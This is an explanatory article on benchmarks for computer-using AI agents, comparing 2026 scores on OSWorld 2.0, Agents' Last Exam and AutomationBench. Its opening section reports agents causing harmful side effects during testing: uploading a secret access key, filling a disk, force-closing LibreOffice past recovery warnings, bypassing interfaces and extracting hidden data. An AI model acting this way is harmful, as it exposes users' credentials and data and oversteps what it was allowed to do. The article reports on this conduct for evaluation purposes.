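An agent can complete a task and still leave the user worse off. The developers added separate checks for harmful side effects to some of the tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab with a file containing a secret access key, which anyone able to read the project could then have used. In another, an agent saw that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task. This filled the disk completely and could have crashed the system.

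Agents also forced their way past obstacles. In one run, an agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%.

These two percentages do not measure harm. Bypassing a form is a sensible shortcut in many spreadsheet tasks, but it can also skip a warning or confirmation. The leaked key and the full disk are clearer evidence of a problem, but two single cases do not show how common such damage is.

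OpenAI has since reported progress on a related test, in which it ran several models in the same general harness on computer tasks that it selected because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI built the test, so the comparison with Anthropic's models is weaker evidence than the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

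### Scores since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly over the summer of 2026, but model developers reported them on different versions of the tasks. OpenAI used the 8 August version and only the tasks that work offline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used the August tasks with later corrections by the benchmark's developers, plus setup and scoring fixes that Anthropic had proposed to them.

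| Version of the tasks | Model | Binary completion (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, all 108 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| August 2026, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 |
| August 2026, offline subset | Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2 |
| August 2026, offline subset | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7 |
| August 2026, with Anthropic's fixes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 |
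| August 2026, with Anthropic's fixes | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 | 75.4 |
| August 2026, with Anthropic's fixes | Claude Fable 5 | 36.1 | 72.9 |

The closest comparison for GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is Opus 5's 70.2%, which the benchmark's developers obtained on the same subset of tasks under their official settings. Opus 4.8's 20.6% is not comparable because it measures binary completion on all the tasks, while Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the subset.

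Opus 5's partial score was 5.2 points higher under Anthropic's conditions than on the offline subset, a larger difference than Fable 5.1's 2.5-point lead over Opus 5 in Anthropic's test. Yutori's leaderboard lists Fable 5.1's 77.9% directly above GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, but the gap could come from the tasks as much as from the models.

Anthropic's comparison of its own models is more reliable because the company ran all three under the same conditions and averaged five runs for each. The results probably understate what the Fable models can do, since they scored zero on any task where their safety filters intervened.

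The progress since June is larger than these differences in testing. Fable 5.1's partial score is 23 points above Opus 4.8's June result, and its binary completion rate is about twice as high. It still failed to finish 58.3% of the tasks. Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 on its own unfinished tasks.

OpenAI describes several changes that address the weaknesses seen in June, but it gives no figures for how much each contributed to the improved OSWorld 2.0 score. When a long session no longer fits in the model's input, software usually replaces the earlier part with a summary, which can leave out details. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier record. OpenAI also says the model is better at taking in new requests without dropping the original ones, and at asking a question when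 the answer could change the result.

### Time per task

OpenAI estimates from simulations of the models' speed that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours, but the comparison is loose because that is the time to finish the task, and agents often leave the work incomplete. Someone who has to find the one wrong field in a claim may lose much of the time saved.

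Prices are also falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1, so each attempt would cost a fifth less if the newer model used the same number of tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### Long tasks without a screen

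Agents' Last Exam tests long professional tasks with a wider set of tools, including commands, code, web access and direct calls to other programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%. Only 34% of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool. If the tasks count equally and the full set has the same mix, an agent that failed all of them could still score up to 66%. A score of 59.3% therefore reflects long professional work in general and is weak evidence of how well a model operates a screen.

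AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents without a screen. An agent works in a simulated company and receives a single instruction, such as one a sales or finance department might give. It has to find the right calls among 47 applications, make dozens of them in sequence, follow several layers of company policy and ignore planted distractions. It passes only if the whole workflow is correct.

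In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-6 Astra passed 41.4% of the workflows and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31.4%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, according to Anthropic's own table, cited in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026). Fable 5.2 also scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of tasks like those clients give freelancers, up from its predecessor's 17.9%.

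The best of these models still failed 46% of the AutomationBench workflows, although it did not have to find buttons or move a pointer. Finding the right API call is also difficult, so the failures may not all come from poor memory or checking. But the result supports the OSWorld 2.0 developers' view that better clicking alone would not make agents reliable on long tasks.
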